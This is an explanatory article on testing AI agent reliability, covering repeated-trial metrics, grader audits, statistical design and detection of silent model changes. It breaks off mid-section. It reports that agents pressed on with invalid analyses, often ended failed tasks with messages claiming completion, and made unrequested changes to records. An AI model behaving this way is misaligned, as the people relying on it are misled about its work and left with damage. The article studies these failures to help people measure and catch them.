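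In one task, inspectors at an electronics factory accept or reject circuit boards by eye. The agent first has to check whether their judgements match an answer key, using a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The benchmark requires at least 0.60. The inspectors scored 0.46, then 0.55 after the factory rewrote its criteria. The agent should have stopped there and reported that the factory could not rely on inspection by eye. On their first attempts, all 13 agents calculated both values correctly but still went on to analyse reject rates that depended on the inspections.

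Peng and colleagues found the same pattern across the benchmark when they compared decisions at the same point in a task, changing only the data. The agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the data allowed them to continue, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Models from six providers shared this tendency to continue, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

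How bad these errors were depends on the grader. The automatic scorer counted a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report warned readers not to rely on it. Human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the agent acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where it should not have continued.

Changing the instructions affected some models more than others. When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop would count as finishing the job, its accuracy on decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%. But its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%, because it more often stopped when it should have carried on. In the circuit-board task, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped under the new instructions.

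### Longer tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, an agent completes an n-step task with probability sⁿ, and does so k times in a row with probability s^(nk). Under this assumption, completing a six-step refund eight times in a row is as likely as completing one 48-step task. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step has a 74% chance of completing one refund and an 8.5% chance of completing eight in a row. For a twelve-step refund, the chances fall to 54% and 0.7%.

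Real errors aren't independent, because an agent may correct a mistake, or one misunderstanding may spoil everything that follows. Khanal and colleagues therefore measured the effect of task length directly. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with estimated human completion times ranging from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten openly available models three times on each task under each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 of 23,760 planned trials.

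The effect depended on the type of work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One possible reason is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. A long document may take a person hours to read, but an agent can open it with one command.

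These scores give partial credit, so they are not success rates. For example, one software task gives 0.25 for finding the cause of a slow database query, 0.35 for fixing it, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent could score 0.80 and still hand over a program that fails its tests. The decline from 0.90 to 0.44 shows that agents completed less of the longer jobs, but it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to complete one three times in a row.

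Khanal and colleagues also report that the variance of success rates rose most with task length for the strongest models, by a factor of at least 2.37, compared with at most 1.26 for mid-tier models. But they calculated this variance across tasks, so the increase is weak evidence about whether a model repeats its successes. A strong model that passes nearly every short task and half of the long ones would show a large increase even if it gave the same result on every repeat. A weak model that fails nearly all the long tasks would show little variance on them. This difference is why they treat the increase as a sign of capability.

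The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of trials. The researchers identified a meltdown when an agent's choice of tools suddenly became more disorderly over five calls. They suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious plans, which can fail. Their detector would miss an agent stuck repeating a single call, because its behavior would look orderly. Adding a memory to the harness did not improve long-task scores for any of the ten models.

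The research organisation METR summarises how task length affects success with a time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. Its best-known figure uses a 50% success rate, and it also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, since log 0.8 / log 0.5 is 0.32. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

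A business that needs 99% success should therefore not plan around a 50% horizon, or even an 80% one. The horizon also combines results from different tasks, so, as Khanal and colleagues point out, a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks doesn't show whether repeated attempts at the same task would have the same outcome.

### Reliability and accuracy over time

Models have become much more accurate in recent years, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that their reliability has improved far less. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

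The study divides reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness compares an agent's normal accuracy with its accuracy when the researchers reword requests, change data formats or make tools fail.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how much harm follows.

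The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

Over 24 months of releases, the overall score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The agents' stated confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it became no better at predicting which tasks they would pass. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

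Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the study defines consistency. The formula (2p − 1)² gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success, so a model can improve while its score stays the same or falls. If a model's success rate p on a task rises from 10% to 90%, its consistency score stays at 0.64, while its pass^8 rises from almost zero to 43%. If the rate rises from zero to 50%, the consistency score falls from 1 to 0. A shop that wants correct refunds should also look at pass^k before concluding that a newer model is no more dependable.

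The group's online tracker still showed little progress as of November 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page reports low outcome consistency and a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

The newest models in the published study were of the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later results from Thinkingbox are more encouraging. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 trials on 231 tasks, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4, even though Astra's average success rate was lower. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain its better repeatability. This is only one benchmark, and Astra also had more than three times as many tasks that it never completed. Still, the results suggest that the plateau may not apply to the newest models.

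Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested performed well when a tool failed, but rewording a request without changing its meaning still caused trouble for many, and some became noticeably less accurate.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a test of this kind of reliability on easy questions. The test has 544 elementary text and image prompts covering 20 basic abilities, and it measures whether models can answer them, and slight variations on them, every time. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word, so a long task or an obscure policy can't explain a failure.

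Google's announcement reports significant progress over the previous six months but gives no scores. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This should keep the test difficult, but it also means a model's failure rate on the new questions will overstate how often it fails on everyday questions in general.

### Do retries make pass^k irrelevant?

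A shop might object that it doesn't need eight successes in a row, because the agent can try again after a failure. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time. On this view, pass@k is more useful than pass^k, which is needlessly strict.

The objection holds for some jobs. A coding agent can write a program, run a good set of tests on a separate copy and start again if the program fails them, so a failed attempt wastes only time and money. For most business tasks, though, nobody has a set of correct answers that would show an attempt has failed.

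Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials from 12 models to see how many looked like successes. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message that marked the job as done and asked no further question. In 81%, it had also called a tool that changes records. In 67%, it had done both and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. Someone relying on these signs would have noticed only about a third of the failures.

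Suppose the shop's agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the shop notices one failure in three. If the shop retries whenever it notices a failure, and a failed attempt leaves no damage, the final success rate is 0.8 / (1 − 0.2 × 1/3), or about 86%. Even unlimited retries can't raise the rate further, because the shop accepts the unnoticed failures as successes.

Failed attempts can also leave damage behind. In 43% of the failed trials, the database contained changes that the task did not call for. The shop may be able to delete a duplicate ticket but may not recover a payment to the wrong customer. In a test, each of the k attempts starts with a clean database, whereas a retry in a working shop starts with whatever the previous attempt left. A pass@k score can therefore overstate how well retries would work in practice.

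Retrying after a false report of failure is also risky. If the agent has issued the $80 refund but the confirmation doesn't arrive, a second attempt may pay the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by having its payment system reject a second refund for the same order, but it must set this up before relying on retries.

Retries also do little to fix recurring failures. GPT-6 Astra failed all 20 attempts at each of 147 tasks, so another attempt would be unlikely to help. Switching to another model might help, since Kimi-K3 completed most of those tasks at least once. But the shop would still have to know which answer was right, and switching would not have helped with the circuit boards, where all 13 agents made the same mistake.

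Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their work before using it. An agent that issues refunds on its own has no such reviewer, so the shop needs to know how consistently the agent gets them right on the first attempt.

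## How should a repeated test be designed?

A tester should make most decisions about a repeated test before running the first trial. If she chooses the tasks or the definition of success after seeing some results, she may favour the choices that make the agent look good, even without meaning to.

### Stating the claim and defining success

The shop could begin by writing down the claim it hopes to support: "This version of our agent handles at least 95% of our customers' refund requests correctly." The claim covers one version, so a new model or harness needs a new test. It concerns the shop's customers, so the tasks should come from their requests. The shop also has to define "correctly", and the 95% figure determines how many trials it needs.

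For the damaged $80 order, the shop can keep the earlier definition of success and add that the agent must make no other changes to the database. The instructions also have to include every requirement the grader will check. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that if a task omits a file path the grader looks for, the test measures how well the agent guesses.

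Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much such gaps matter. They tested agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, with three trials per task. They then rewrote the instructions to state what the grading programs checked for. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 45% of tasks in all three trials with the original instructions and 58% with the clearer ones, so some of its apparent unreliability came from the wording of the tasks. The shop should still keep some ambiguous requests in its test, because real customers write them, but it should decide in advance how the agent ought to respond, such as by asking a question, and grade that.

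If the grader gives partial credit, the tester also needs a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 agent tasks with a pass mark of 75%. Completing the task counts for 80% of the score and recovering from tool faults for 20%, and any forbidden action reduces the score to zero. The main tests injected no tool faults, so every agent that took no forbidden action got the full 20% for recovery and could pass with only 69% of the task complete.

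Moving the pass mark can also change which model looks most reliable. Ye and colleagues ranked the models by how many tasks they passed on all three trials, then compared the rankings at different pass marks using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.93 at a pass mark of 0.80 but 0.74 at 0.90, where about 12 of the 91 pairs changed order. A tester who picks the pass mark after the trials can therefore influence the ranking.

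### Choosing the tasks

The simplest source of tasks is a random sample of past requests. If the shop tests only simple refunds, more trials will make its estimate for simple refunds more precise but won't show how the agent handles other requests. The sample should include requests that the agent ought to refuse, since the agents in the quality-control benchmark did far worse when they should have stopped than when they could continue. Past failures are useful tasks too, but the shop should count their results separately, because including them would make the agent's overall failure rate look too high.

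Near-identical tasks add less information than the same number of distinct tasks. Claw-Eval has 300 tasks but 245 distinct scenarios, because some scenarios appear in both Chinese and English. An agent that misunderstands a scenario in one language may well misunderstand it in the other.

### Identical and varied conditions

If every trial uses the same wording and starting state, differences between the results come from randomness in the model, the tools, the simulated customer or the grader. Identical trials therefore measure consistency. To measure robustness, the tester changes one condition, such as the wording or the date format, and compares the results with those from the original version. She needs to repeat both versions, because if the agent fails one time in ten with the original wording, a single failure with a new wording is almost no evidence that the change made a difference.

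The identical trials should use the same settings as the working system. Setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise can change how well the agent performs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that one coding agent solved 31% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce the variance of the results.

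Even cosmetic changes to the test environment can affect results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the appearance of the desktop without changing what the task required. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61% of tasks on all three trials when the environment stayed the same, but 56% when two of the three trials had a different appearance. GPT-5's drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

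Ye and colleagues tested how agents cope with tool faults by giving each call to a simulated service a fixed chance of returning an error or responding a few seconds late. As they raised this chance from zero to 60%, the share of tasks that agents passed at least once in three trials barely changed, but the share they passed all three times fell by up to 24 points. Counting a task as passed after one success in three trials would have hidden most of this decline.

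Retrying can get past a temporary error but not misleading or ambiguous information. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent receives an email request to notify "Manager Zhang", and the contact list contains three people named Zhang. The agent should ask which one is meant. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three trials, because emailing any Zhang without asking first broke a safety rule.

The simulated user is also one of the test conditions. Ye and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 both to play the user and to grade the answers in 38 conversations. When they used GPT-5.4 for both roles instead, the share of conversations that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed three times out of three fell from 66% to 34%, and Gemini dropped from second to third among the three agents they retested. Because they changed both roles at once, the result doesn't show whether the new user or the new grader caused the change.

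To support a claim about customers in general, the shop should use a range of real wordings and accounts, because customers write in different ways. Identical trials are more useful for finding out why the agent fails. If it fails every time on one wording, the wording is probably the cause, but if it fails some of the time on every wording, randomness is more likely.

### How many tasks, and how many trials of each?

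Suppose the shop can afford 500 trials. It could run 500 tasks once each or 100 tasks five times each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the average success rate for T tasks with K trials each:

variance = between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (TK)

The between-task variance measures how much the agent's true success rate, p, differs from task to task. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), a quantity that is highest when the agent succeeds at a task half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured average is likely to be from the true average.

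For example, take an agent with an average success rate of 70%, a between-task variance of 0.09 and a within-task variance of 0.12. With 100 tasks and five trials each, the variance of the estimated success rate is 0.09/100 + 0.12/500 = 0.00114, which gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. With 500 tasks and one trial each, it is 0.09/500 + 0.12/500 = 0.00042, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. More trials on the same 100 tasks could not bring the standard error below 3.0 points, because repeats don't reduce the between-task part of the variance.

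| Use of 500 trials | Standard error of the average | Largest k for which the test can estimate pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 trial each | 2.0 points | 1 |
| 250 tasks, 2 trials each | 2.4 points | 2 |
| 100 tasks, 5 trials each | 3.4 points | 5 |
| 50 tasks, 10 trials each | 4.5 points | 10 |
| 25 tasks, 20 trials each | 6.2 points | 20 |

The shop still needs repeats to measure consistency. With one trial per task, an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks looks the same as one that fails 30% of the time on every task. With two trials per task, the first agent's results would never differ within a task, while the second's would differ on 42% of tasks. The example agent's results would differ on 24%, which is twice its within-task variance. To estimate pass^k, the shop needs at least k trials of each task.

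Writing a new task usually costs more than repeating an old one. If writing a task costs as much as c trials, the shop gets the most precise average for its budget by running about √(c × within-task variance / between-task variance) trials per task. With the variances above and c = 20, that is about five trials per task.

These standard errors apply to a claim about all the requests from which the shop drew its tasks. If the claim covers only the 100 tasks in the test, the standard error excludes variation between tasks and is 1.5 points. Published comparisons often don't make clear which of these claims they support.

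Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary on a fixed set of tasks. They tested three coding models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, on 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the 12 combinations on the full set ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many papers report a single run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to luck.

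The typical standard deviation between rounds was 1.5 points, which over 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, close to the 0.12 in the example. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, a tester needs nine rounds per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 rounds, because halving the difference quadruples the number required. Even 36 rounds would show only which agent is better at those 500 tasks. Agents with more consistent results would need fewer rounds.

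### Keeping trials independent

The variance formula applies only if one trial of a task doesn't affect the next. Suppose the refund agent pays the customer in its first trial and the tester forgets to reset the database. In the second trial, the agent sees that the customer already has a refund and does nothing. The grader finds one $80 refund in the database and records a pass. If twenty trials pass this way, only the first tested whether the agent can issue a refund.

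Caches and memory can have similar effects. If the harness saves the result of its first policy lookup, that one result can help or hurt every later trial. An agent that keeps notes between conversations may copy its earlier answer instead of working out the refund again.

Suppose the shop runs 20 trials in four batches of five, with a separate database for each batch, and the first trial in each batch determines the results of the other four. If all 20 trials succeed, the shop has only four independent successes. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 53%, compared with 13.9% for 20 independent successes.

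Weaker dependence also makes the trials less informative. If results in the same batch have a correlation of r, then n trials in batches of m estimate the success rate about as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent trials. With batches of five and a correlation of 0.5, 20 trials are equivalent to about seven independent ones.

El Filali and Bedar treat the files, caches and simulated services present at the start as part of the test's input, so the tester should save all of them and restore them before each trial. Claw-Eval starts each trial in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the working environment) and resets the logs of the simulated services between trials. It adds the grading files only after the agent has stopped, so that the agent can't read the answers.

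If the agent will have a memory in real use, the tester should leave it on during the test. She can start each session from a saved copy of the same memory and count each session as one trial. Shuffling the tasks also helps, because a success rate that rises or falls with a trial's position then suggests that something is carrying over from earlier trials.

### Checking the grader

A grader can fail good work or pass bad work. If it wrongly fails 1% of successful trials, a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a recorded failure. The tester will at least see these mistakes when she reads the transcripts of failed trials.

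False passes are harder to find than false failures because few people read the transcripts of successful trials. They also limit how low a failure rate the test can establish. If the grader may have passed failures in up to 1% of all trials, no number of recorded successes can show that the failure rate is below 1%.

Ye and colleagues compared their grading method with a language model grading alone. Their method uses programs to check exact rules against the agent's tool calls and the service logs, and a language model to judge open-ended work. The language model alone received the full conversation and the grading code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the combined method found, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from faults. It missed the same 12 violations when it was also given the service logs.

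Human reviewers who didn't know which method had flagged each case agreed with the combined method on all 12 violations. This is good evidence for using programs to check rules that can be stated exactly, such as "never pay before checking identity". But the reviewers also found problems in two of 50 cases that neither method had flagged. The 44% figure therefore counts only the violations that the combined method caught, and both methods may have missed others.

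A tester can audit a grader by randomly sampling both passed and failed trials and asking two people to judge each trial using written rules, without seeing the grader's verdict. When Ye and colleagues did a similar check of 300 items scored by language models, the scores exactly matched human scores 95% of the time. That level of agreement may be high enough for comparing models, but it is too low to support a claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

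The size of the audit matters as much as the size of the test. Suppose the grader records no failures in 3,000 trials, and people check a random 300 of them and find no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the trials could still be failures that the grader missed. Unless the shop knows more about the grader, it can claim only that the failure rate is at most 1%, even though 3,000 correctly graded successes would support a limit of 0.1%.

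The shop can estimate how often the grader catches failures by giving it known ones, including some that testers create on purpose. If it catches 90% of them, 3,000 trials without a recorded failure support a failure rate of no more than about 0.11% (0.1% / 0.9). This assumes that the 90% was not a lucky result and that the grader catches real failures as often as the known ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Feng and colleagues (2026) with a method for calibrating an imperfect AI grader when testing whether a failure rate is below a set limit.

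### Analysing the results

The simplest correct analysis averages the trials for each task. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these averages divided by the square root of the number of tasks, which accounts for both parts of the variance formula. A common mistake is to treat every trial as a separate task. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 trials each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the results as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5.

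Miller brought a more general solution, the clustered standard error, from older work on experiment design to language-model testing. A cluster is a group of results that may rise and fall together, such as repeated trials of one task or five wordings of one request. The tester adds up the differences from the overall average within each cluster, squares each cluster's total and adds the squares. She then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of results. If every task has ten trials that always agree, the clustered standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the one that ignores clusters. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites Miller as finding that the two differed by a factor of more than three on real data.

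A tester comparing two agents should give both the same tasks and analyse the difference on each task. Some tasks are hard for both agents, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on 104 bank-support tasks. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, an increase of 14.5 points with a standard error of 1.2. Treating the two averages as unrelated would have given a standard error of about 4.5.

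However, judging from the other figures in the comparison, the reported 1.2 points is about what randomness between trials alone would produce. It therefore describes the improvement on those 104 tasks, not on bank support in general. The model improved on 69 tasks but got worse on 28, so a different set of tasks could have produced a noticeably different gain.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two paired tests to compare computer-use agents under different conditions. They used one of these, McNemar's test, to compare whether an agent completed each task on every trial. If b tasks changed from unreliable to reliable and c changed the other way, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If an agent becomes reliable on 10 tasks and unreliable on 30, the statistic is 10, which is strong evidence of a decline. If the counts are 90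 and 110, the net loss is still 20 tasks but the statistic is only 2, which could easily be chance.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect partial improvements, such as a rise from one success in three attempts to two. When Kimi K2.5 received clearer instructions, the number of tasks it completed every time did not change significantly under McNemar's test, but its successes per task rose significantly under the Wilcoxon test.

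Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which rely on averages following a bell curve, are often far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. After 19 successes, it gives a 95% range of about 85% to 105%, which includes impossible values. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods or other non-Bayesian formulas instead. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian range after 19 successes is 76% to 99%. In a repeated test, the tester should judge sample size by the number of tasks, not trials, so 20 tasks with 50 trials each count as a sample of 20.

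Comparing more agents creates more chances for a false alarm. Six agents make 15 pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that ranking claims need both paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of pairs, so each of the 15 comparisons would be tested at 0.33% instead of 5%.

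The tester can check the whole procedure by comparing an agent with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this null test, where any difference beyond chance points to a fault in the method. It also sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no meaningful change. The shop could treat two versions of its agent as equivalent if their success rates differ by less than two percentage points. To show this, it would need the whole range of plausible differences to lie within two points of zero. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test may have too few tasks to detect one.

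## Does the evidence still hold after time passes or the system changes?

Suppose the refund agent passes its test in March. By June it may run on a different model, follow new instructions or serve different customers, all under the same name. How far the March results still apply depends on what changed, and the shop can see only some of those changes.

### What can change

The table separates the shop, which runs the agent, from an outside tester, who can only send requests and read the replies. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message.

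| What can change | Example | Can the shop see it? | Can an outside tester see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider retrains or replaces the model | Only if the provider announces it | Only if the provider announces it |
| Serving software and hardware | Requests go to different processors | Rarely | Rarely |
| System prompt | A new rule limits the length of replies | Its own, but not one the provider adds | No |
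| Harness | The agent keeps less of its earlier reasoning | Yes, if the shop runs it | No |
| Tools | The order database changes its date format | Yes, in the logs | No |
| Stored memory | Old notes about customers build up | Yes, if the shop stores it | No |
| Data | The refund policy changes | Yes | Only if it is public |
| Users | Holiday shoppers ask about gifts | Yes, in the logs | No |

Some hidden changes are deliberate and some are accidents. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) give as examples routing errors, further training, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. They also cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put modified system prompts into xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X.

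### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of drift, compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each version was told to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June version had stopped writing out its steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 50% to 76% over the same period.

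The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite numbers, in which the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On this account, the model's behavior changed without any change in its mathematical ability.

Chen and colleagues then revised their test to use half primes and half composites, which produced the figures above. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on that mixture, so the March version was doing more than guessing. Both findings can be right, because the critics left out composites with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the composites in that range have one. The March version could probably identify composites with a small factor but not the rest.

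The programming results depended even more on how they were graded. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at writing these programs but worse at following the instruction to return only code. The formatting marks would still cause failures for a business that feeds the output straight into other software.

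The study also checked for randomness by running the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on an opinion survey. Only 2.8% of answers changed between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs, compared with 27% between March and June. An average score can also hide changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by about four points, but 12% of its answers changed, so the update had corrected some answers and made others wrong.

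More frequent testing suggested that large drops in performance were unusual. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly, and most of the changes it found were below 5%, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Faults in the service around the model

A model's answers can get worse even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in Claude's answers to three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally inserted wrong tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The third sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates for the next token.

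Anthropic's tests before and after deployment did not catch the decline. The company says the tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Users gave the first warnings, but their reports initially looked like ordinary complaints. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, announced that the company had found the causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began.

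The first fault was hard to find. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded 65% of the time and the others 95%. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the average success rate would fall by 0.24 points, too little for a test of ordinary size to detect. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 4.8 points, but only around the peak. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user sent to the wrong server once would probably be sent there again. A tester who ran all her trials in one session might therefore have reached only good servers or only bad ones.

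Anthropic responded by planning to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A different kind of fault followed in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the coding agent Claude Code made it worse between March and April, although the model's weights and the programming interface (API) that other developers use were unaffected. LeadDev lists the changes as a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words.

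Anthropic had tested the lower reasoning effort before releasing it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, results were only slightly worse on most tasks, but users soon complained and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A researcher testing the same model through the API with her own harness would have found nothing wrong in those six weeks.

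### Detecting a changed model from its answers

A tester can look for hidden changes by asking the same simple questions on two dates and comparing the spread of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, so the questions can take very little work to write.

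*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five questions that ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. The researchers store 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted source and later compare them with 50 new ones.

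Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 stored answers were 7, but only 20 of 50 new ones were. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the model's preference for 7 would be 620/1,050, or 59%, and the tester would expect about 29.5 sevens among the new answers. The chi-squared statistic takes each count's difference from its expected value, squares it, divides by the expected value and adds the results. Here it is 7.9. If nothing had changed, a value at least this large would occur in about 1 in 200 comparisons, which is a p-value of 0.005.

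Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values so that a strong difference on one question can raise an alarm even if the other questions show none. They average tan(π(0.5 − p)) across the questions and convert the average back into a single p-value. If one p-value is 0.005 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is about 0.025, which raises an alarm at the usual 5% level.

Researchers tried a test for detecting model substitution on 16 current models, including substitutions within the same family. For the four models they examined in detail, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, which cost less than five cents. But it can also report a change when only a setting has changed, and it can't distinguish a new model from a hidden prompt or an added tool.

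Miao and colleagues designed the method to check companies that resell access to other firms' models, because some of these companies substitute cheaper ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied a similar test to unofficial resellers and found that the model one of them sold as GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official model. It also warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is honest.

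A more sensitive method uses the probabilities behind the answer, which some providers return on request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the log probability of each likely first token. These values fluctuate slightly, so the researchers average them over several requests on each date and measure the average gap between two dates. They then shuffle the results between the two dates many times. If the shuffled gap is rarely as large as the real one, the model or its servers have probably changed. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training.

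The team checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Nobody outside the providers knew whether a model had really changed, so the researchers set a strict threshold for flagging a change. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

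The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing within three months of a test. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, so a shop should prefer its own provider's rate.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. For the rest, they used prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, but after even a tiny change in the model's weights it tends to produce only one. They found these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. Over 23 days, they detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One matched a public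 notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

These methods are cheap enough to run all the time. Hourly checks of the probabilities cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, whereas a project that reran ordinary benchmarks four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. But whether or not they raise an alarm, these checks can't show whether refunds have got worse, because they don't test the shop's harness, tools or data. The shop should treat an alarm as a reason to rerun its refund tests.

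### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the fairest comparison is along each row:

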